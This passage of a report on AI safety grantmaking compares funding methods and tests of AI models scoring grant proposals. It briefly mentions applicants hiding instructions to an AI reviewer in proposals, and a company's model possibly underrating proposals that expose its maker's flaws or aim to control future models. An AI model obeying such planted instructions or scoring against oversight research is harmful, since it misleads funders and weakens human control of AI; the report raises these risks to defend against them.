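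Matching pledges, in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) promises money on condition that other donors also give, make the curves even harder. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted such pledges, because it counted the outside money they would attract. The critic suspected that most recommenders didn't understand how this worked and that several had left the settings at their defaults.

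### When SFF had more to read

In SFF's 2026 round, applications grew but evaluators' time didn't. Recommenders had about 200 proposals to consider, up from about 120 the year before. SFF asked them to skim all of these and form opinions on at least 50, and told them the work would take 30 hours. If recommenders spent all 30 hours on 50 proposals, they would have an average of 36 minutes for each and no time to skim the others or attend meetings.

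At one stage, recommenders had an hour to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds for each. The critic doesn't recall reading any application in full, and says recommenders often used AI summaries because the forms were long. Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision.

SFF's organisers disputed some of this. They said recommenders had divided the detailed work among themselves, and shorter forms would attract more careless applications. They also pointed to speculation grants, which selected individuals can approve early. These had supplied more than $8 million in April and May.

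Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has taken part in four SFF rounds, is more positive about the S-process but also thinks it was breaking down under the load. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he says he has always spent more than the expected 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt short of time. This was after the number of proposals had grown by only two thirds.

Mowshowitz would also have been happy for his choices to receive far more money than the round had, which supports Alexander's side of the dispute. If other recommenders feel the same, a larger funder could look through SFF's recommendations for projects that still need money before trying to create new ones.

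SFF spends little time on evaluation for the sums involved. In 2025, twelve recommenders allocated $34 million, and SFF made 89 grants that year. At 30 hours per recommender, that is 360 hours in total, or about four hours for a grant averaging almost $400,000. Even if recommenders worked three times as long, SFF probably spent too little time. In the rough example in the section on lotteries, another 40 hours of investigation was worth its cost on grants above $200,000.

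### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, helped develop SFF's software. In 2026 he launched a funding platform based on the same idea. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes several changes meant to save time:

- The application has four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submitting.
- Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. Staff rate and label every application first.
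- Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, up to an amount they choose for each. They don't have to attend meetings.
- Rounds take place every three months, with about two months between the first deadline and the decisions.

When two funders or evaluators support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if their budgets are equal, and the first supports a project up to $100,000 and the second up to $150,000, each pays half of the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

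The platform also supports regranting. A regrantor can give a project $10,000 straight away, and if the project wins money in the next full round, the first $10,000 of that money refills the regrantor's budget. Regrantors therefore run out of money unless they back projects that the evaluators later choose to fund. This protects funders against poor judgement, but it also discourages the independent bets that make regranting attractive. Habryka encourages funders to reduce this effect by giving regrantors a partial refund when a project narrowly misses funding.

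Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. On $20 million of grants, evaluators would share $400,000. Lightcone Commons expects this to pay slightly less than industry but more than most nonprofit work. The fee doesn't depend on how the projects turn out, so it rewards evaluators for persuading funders to trust them. Good judgement should help them do that, but fame might too.

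The first round's grants are now decided. In *Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why* (2026), one of the round's evaluators reports that funders sent about $5 million through the evaluator's ranking. The evaluator received a fee of about $100,000, part of which paid for research by others. They hadn't expected to direct so much money and would have spent more time on the work if they had known. They had been told that the ranking probably attracted money because it was so different from everyone else's.

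About 53% of the $5 million went to policy, 26% to improving how people reason and share information, 17% to advocacy, and only 4% to AI safety research. The evaluator admits not knowing what good safety research looks like, sometimes relied on other people's opinions of it, and could no longer remember the details of one $100,000 recommendation. This shows that an open market for evaluators can attract money to someone whose strengths lie outside alignment research, though one person's account of one round doesn't show that the platform chooses badly. Funders who want technical work judged well still need to check the evaluator's expertise.

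### Applicants as reviewers

The Volkswagen Foundation tried distributed review with 140 proposals and 323 reviewers, and compared the applicants' choices with those of a conventional panel. The two procedures agreed on only three awards.

Two good panels might not have agreed much more often, so the low agreement may not be a failure. Suppose two separate groups each use three reviewers per proposal, and a single reviewer's reliability is 0.3. Under the reliability model from earlier in this report, the groups' average scores will correlate at 0.56. If each group picks ten of 140 proposals, they will share about three on average. If they chose at random, they would usually share one or none.

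Redrawing the applicants' reviews at random, another way to measure luck, left an average of 5.49 of ten awards unchanged. A completely new set of reviewers would probably agree with fewer of the original awards, because the redrawn reviews came from the original ones and carried over some of their luck. So the trial shows that distributed review is noisy, but it doesn't show that the panel was better. Testing that would require comparing what the projects achieved.

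The great advantage of distributed review is that the supply of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. If 10,000 teams apply and each reviews three other proposals at two hours each, every proposal gets three reviews. The total is still 60,000 hours, but each team contributes only six. Writing a full proposal takes at least 25 days, so reviewing would add about 3% to that work.

Applicants who review each other's proposals may be tempted to mark down competitors. If ten of 140 proposals will win and an applicant reviews five proposals, on average only 0.36 of those five would be winners. Sabotage would therefore rarely help an individual much, though it could ruin the scores if many applicants tried it. A funder can remove the direct incentive by splitting applicants into two groups with separate budgets and having each group review the other's proposals. But one group may contain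 more of the best proposals than its budget can cover.

In alignment, applicants would also see rivals' unpublished ideas, including some that might speed up AI capabilities. The funder would have to screen for those ideas before sending proposals out. And if rapid growth brings in mostly newcomers, many proposals would get three reviews from people who know little about alignment. The funder could use applicants' reviews mainly to identify proposals near the funding line, then add one experienced reviewer for each of those.

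### Choosing between them

The hours spent on each award differ widely. The table includes Coefficient Giving's staff investigations for comparison, but that figure counts all of its AI safety staff's working time, so it overstates the hours spent investigating grants.

| Method | Who judges | Rough hours per award |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's investigations | staff grantmakers | up to 560 |
| Regranting at Manifund | mostly one individual | 8 staff hours, plus the regrantor's time |
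| S-process at SFF | several part-time recommenders | 4, or 12 if they work three times as long as planned |
| Distributed review | other applicants | 84 |

The last figure assumes three two-hour reviews per proposal and one award for every 14 proposals. It is high because it includes reviews of rejected proposals. Applicants do nearly all of this work. Coefficient's figure includes finding founders and advising grantees, which the other methods mostly leave out.

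Regranting gives a funder the most freedom to choose experts, because the funder can pick a specialist for each research area. The S-process also makes this possible if recommenders stay within their fields, as Lightcone Commons allows them to. In distributed review, the evaluators are whoever applies.

All three can be gamed. A regrantor's friends can ask for money directly. In the S-process, Ben could pretend not to value X. Ana would then pay for all of X, and Ben could give his whole $300,000 to Z, leaving Y with only $100,000. Mowshowitz thinks such tricks are too obvious to be worth trying. Lightcone Commons shows each ranking to the other evaluators and funders by default, so they could ask why Ben left out a project he had praised. That check works among a dozen people who know one another, but it may weaken as more join.

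**Conflicts of interest** are harder to avoid. The first-round evaluator estimated that 30% to 40% of the money they directed went to people they were close to or had some other clear conflict with, including a former partner. They disclosed these ties to the funders and didn't recommend themselves or their own company. Disclosure lets a funder discount a recommendation, but the funder still doesn't know by how much. When a grant's main supporter has a close tie to the recipient, it would help to also require support from someone without one. In distributed review, every reviewer has the same conflict, which is easier to design around.

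Temporary evaluators are also easier to let go if the money disappears. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. After such a fall, a funder that had hired hundreds of permanent grantmakers based on the value of AI shares would have to dismiss many of them, while one that used part-time evaluators could hold fewer rounds.

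## Can AI systems do part of the reviewing?

AI systems can probably do some of the first sorting, but nobody has shown that they can choose which proposals to fund. In the largest test on grant proposals, a medium-sized open model was worth about half a human reviewer. Newer models do fairly well at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones. Running one model many times adds little, because it tends to make the same mistakes. AI also helps applicants write more proposals, which leaves more to review.

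Software can check whether an application is complete, and some funders already use it to match proposals with reviewers. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, includes the Swiss National Science Foundation's system as a case study. The harder jobs for AI are screening out weak proposals, scoring the rest, finding errors in a plan and forecasting what a project will achieve.

### How la Caixa screens proposals

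The la Caixa Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses AI to screen a biomedical programme that gets 500 to 700 applications a year and funds roughly one in fifteen to twenty. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe the procedure:

1. Three small language models, trained on past proposals and their scores, each place every new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class.
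2. If all three models choose the bottom class, two people who have served on the programme's selection committees look at the proposal.
3. If either person has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to full review. The foundation drops it only if both agree with the models.

In 2023 the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals. Human checkers kept 35 of these, none of which won a grant, and removed the other 63. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2026 rules, three or four reviewers assess each proposal in full review. At that rate, removing 63 proposals saves about 190 to 250 reviews, or 13% of the total, but requires 196 quick checks. Many of the checkers doubted that this was worth the effort.

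In a trial the year before, the foundation ran the system without acting on its results. The system would have removed 86 of 546 proposals, including one that went on to win a grant. Removing 86 at random would have lost about five winners. The lost project was unlike those that usually succeed, and models trained on past scores are likely to wrongly reject such projects. The human checkers also rejected another future winner, which the models had not flagged but the foundation had added to the proposals being checked, so a quick human check is an imperfect safeguard. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wanted applicants to have a right of appeal, but the 2026 rules still allow none at this stage.

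An alignment funder could copy the human checks more easily than it could copy the models, which need many scored proposals in a stable format. La Caixa couldn't extend the method to its innovation programme because it had too little data there and the criteria varied too much.

A general-purpose language model needs no such training, but it can be a poor filter. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley et al., 2026) tested an unnamed model on the objectives of 959 Indian proposals. The model dropped 175 of the 323 that a committee had selected, while a keyword search dropped 68. The model's instructions were strict, and it let through only 244 proposals, so it would have dropped at least 79 of the committee's selections even with perfect judgement. A looser cutoff would help, but a funder would discover the problem only if people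 read some of the rejected proposals.

### How well do models score proposals?

Sandström and Thelwall tested several models on 142 Swedish fellowship applications from 1994, the same ones used in the disputed estimate of bias against women. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The best result was 0.33, from Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had read only titles and summaries. According to the paper, the best agreement was about 56% of that between human reviewers, but the human figure comes from just 26 proposals that two panels had scored, so the true percentage could be anywhere from about 40% to 100%. The models tested were medium-sized open models that a funder can run on its own computers, and they are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

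*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. Gemma 3 27B again did best. Its average score over ten runs correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Given two proposals, it would agree with reviewers about which was better 57% to 61% of the time. It was given only two sections of each application, so it might do better with the full text.

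The same data give a rough idea of how much human reviewing the model could replace:

1. The model's scores correlated at 0.186 with individual reviewers' scores, and reviewers' scores correlated at 0.242 with one another.
2. Dividing 0.186 by √0.242 removes the effect of individual reviewers' errors. The result, 0.38, estimates how well the model tracks the opinion that a very large group of reviewers would reach.
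3. A single reviewer tracks that opinion at √0.242, or 0.49.
4. Squaring these figures gives reliabilities of 0.14 for the model and 0.24 for the reviewer. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.14 is what about half a reviewer would achieve.

An AI system that scored every proposal, even if it were worth only half a human reviewer, could help the funder in the earlier example, which had 3,000 human reviews for 10,000 applications. When the funder picked 3,000 applications at random to review, about 17% of its awards went to the truly best proposals. If it used the AI scores to choose the 3,000, then combined them with the human scores, the share would rise to about 31%. With a system as good as one reviewer, it would be about 36%. Both figures are below the 44% that the funder achieved before applications grew tenfold, and both assume that the system's errors are unrelated to the reviewers'.

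### Tests with newer models

Most tests of newer models use public conference papers instead of confidential proposals. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would rate an accepted paper higher than a rejected one about 71% of the time.

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could also tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Human ratings also distinguished the papers chosen for talks from other accepted papers, but the models couldn't. The comparison favours the humans, since their ratings help decide which papers become talks. Still, it suggests that models are more useful for finding weak work than for identifying the best. Newer models may have improved on this.

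Funders should rely on a model's rankings rather than its raw scores. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT-5 gave ICLR papers an average of 6.8, while human reviewers gave them 4.3. If funders applied a fixed cutoff based on human scores to the model's scores, almost everything would pass.

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, tried a more elaborate system in which AI agents researched each proposal, then compared proposals in pairs more than a thousand times. The organisation reports in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* that the system was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying which of more than 200 past applications had received funding. Ranking the current pool cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual process. The result is promising, but the organisation gives no accuracy figures, and the agents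 might have found announcements of past winners online. People still review every proposal.

Models can also look for specific errors. Thorne, James and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) by planting flaws, such as impossible timetables and missing staff, in six British computer science applications. A small open model found about 21% of the flaws. It found 29% when it read a few sections at a time and 17% when it read everything at once. It missed nearly all the clarity problems, such as unexplained abbreviations.

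More capable AI systems seem to find more when they review work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature journals and found that AI reviewers raised correct points that the human reviewers missed. A grant evaluator could ask the applicant about the points an AI raises, which is safer than letting the model turn them into a score.

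### Agreement is not accuracy

Most of these tests measure whether a model agrees with human reviewers, who are unreliable. A model can agree with them because it can identify good research or because it shares their biases.

Suppose, as in earlier examples, that reviewers' collective opinion correlates at 0.5 with what projects later achieve. A model that forecast those achievements perfectly would correlate with one of the UK reviewers at only 0.5 × 0.49, or about 0.25, which is hardly more than another reviewer would. A model that perfectly copied the collective opinion would correlate at 0.49 and look twice as good, despite being much worse at predicting results.

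A better test compares scores with results. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) ran one at a neutron research facility in Tennessee, described in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared every pair of proposals in each round, and its rankings correlated with the human ones at between 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers then compared the rankings of accepted proposals with later publications, using a measure on which an unrelated ranking would score about 0.5. The model scored 0.48 and the human reviewers 0.47 for one instrument, and 0.54 and 0.51 for another. The model was no worse than the reviewers, but neither clearly picked out the productive projects. This may be partly because rejected proposals never became experiments, so the test covered a narrower range of proposals.

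Each AI comparison of two proposals cost less than half a cent, while a human review cost about $55. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of proposals. Comparing every pair among 10,000 proposals would take about 50 million comparisons and cost $230,000, so a large funder would want to compare only some of the pairs.

Tests on past grants can also overstate how well a model predicts, because it may have learned from its training data how the projects turned out. To avoid this, a funder can use a model trained before the results appeared, or have a model forecast the outcomes of current grants and wait for the results.

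FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, has published forecasts for named AI safety groups at several levels of funding. One is about whether, by December 2028, two official documents from governments or leading AI companies will cite new work by the research group Forethought as a basis for action. Most of the forecasts can't be scored until around then.

Even accurate forecasts of this kind might be weak evidence of research quality. FutureSearch notes that many AI companies and government institutes already use tools from Transluce, another research group, but private use wouldn't count as success. Each group will also receive only one amount of money, so nobody can directly check what FutureSearch predicted for the other amounts. The background research is already useful, though, because it showed that Timaeus had merged into Resolution since its 2024 funding proposal.

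FutureSearch also lowered its forecasts for many groups in updates because it assumed that governments and AI companies rarely give outsiders formal credit. If that assumption is too pessimistic, many of the forecasts will be too low.

### Why ten runs are not ten reviewers

Averaging helps when errors are independent. If k scores have errors that correlate with one another at r, they contain as much information as

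k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent scores. However many scores a funder adds, the total can never exceed 1/r.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine answered 51 of about 1,000 questions wrong, which should have happened less than once if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Two versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, versus an average of 0.24 between different models.

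Repeated runs of the same model probably share even more of their errors. The table uses a correlation of 0.8 for these runs, which is a guess, and 0.39 for different models. Its other assumptions are that a single score is as reliable as a human reviewer's (0.3) and that the funder supports 10% of proposals.

| Scores averaged | Independent reviewers they equal | Awards to the truly best 10% |
|---|---|---|
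| One reviewer | 1 | 35% |
| Ten runs of one model | 1.2 | 38% |
| Ten different models | 2.2 | 47% |
| Ten independent human reviewers | 10 | 69% |

The studies of correlated errors did not use grant proposals, but the grant experiments are consistent with them. In Thelwall and colleagues' data, going from five runs to ten raised the correlation with reviewers only from 0.24 to 0.26. Thorne and colleagues had one model play five reviewers with different personalities, such as a sceptic and a cost analyst. This panel found no more flaws than a single reading did, and its scores were no more consistent.

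A panel of several people and one AI reviewer looks more useful than a panel of AI reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. Replacing one human with an AI reviewer hardly reduced the variety of criticisms.

Human reviewers may also be less independent than they look. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. If each paper had four reviews and the AI-written ones were spread at random, about a fifth of the papers had at least two AI-written reviews. A funder that wants independent reviews should ask its reviewers whether they used AI, and which model.

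### When applicants use AI too

Applications to twelve research funders in six countries rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon. Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part and expect systems that can draft whole applications to push numbers higher. But Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* quotes them as cautioning that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how AI has changed the volume or quality of applications.

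AI may also make applications look better or more alike. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimated AI use from the wording of proposals submitted by two large American universities. Proposals that showed more AI use were more similar to recently funded work than proposals by the same researcher that showed less. At the NIH, high AI use was associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher than low use, but there was no detectable difference at the US National Science Foundation. Researchers may have used AI more on the proposals they worked hardest on, so the study can't show that AI caused the higher success rate.

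If a model also does the reviewing, wording may matter more. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite their 504 papers in a confident and a hesitant style while keeping the science the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hesitant one higher for 6%. For 21% of papers, only the confident version scored high enough for acceptance. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.5, which scored the confident version higher for 20% of papers and the hesitant one higher for 8%.

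The hesitant versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, a much bigger change than in the confident versions, so the result is mainly evidence of a penalty for hedging. That would be a bad trait in a reviewer of alignment proposals, because honest applicants are uncertain about a lot. Human reviewers may have the same weakness, but the researchers did not ask people to rate the rewritten papers.

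Applicants could also try to fool a model, for example by hiding instructions to it in their proposals. La Caixa's procedure limits the damage, because an applicant who fools its models gains only an ordinary human review. Applicants would have a much stronger incentive to cheat if a model's score counted towards the award.

A ban on AI-written applications is hard to enforce. The NIH announced in 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as applicants' original work, but Rees and Wilsdon doubt that funders can police such rules. A limit on applications per person, like the one Fang and Casadevall proposed for their lottery, would be easier to enforce and would reduce the total number of applications whether or not applicants use AI.

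### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

Proposals contain unpublished ideas, and the NIH and the Australian Research Council have banned their reviewers from analysing them with generative AI. For Thelwall and colleagues' study, the UK funder kept the proposals on a system cut off from the internet, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. Stanford Impact Labs let applicants opt out, and Ding and colleagues used commercial services that promised not to retain data. An alignment funder might use such services for most proposals but keep those with dangerous technical details on its own computers, even if that means using a weaker model.

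A model's maker may also have an interest in the result. Thelwall and colleagues warn that commercial models can reflect their creators' political priorities. In alignment, a company's model could score proposals that aim to expose flaws in that company's products or develop ways to control its future models.

The bias can be unintentional. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judging other models' answers tends to accept wrong answers when it makes the same mistake itself, especially if the models are related. A model might also underrate a proposal to study a weakness it shares, though no study has tested this with grant proposals. A funder could have models from rival companies score each proposal, and ask a person to check whenever one company's model gives an unusually low score to research on that company's products.
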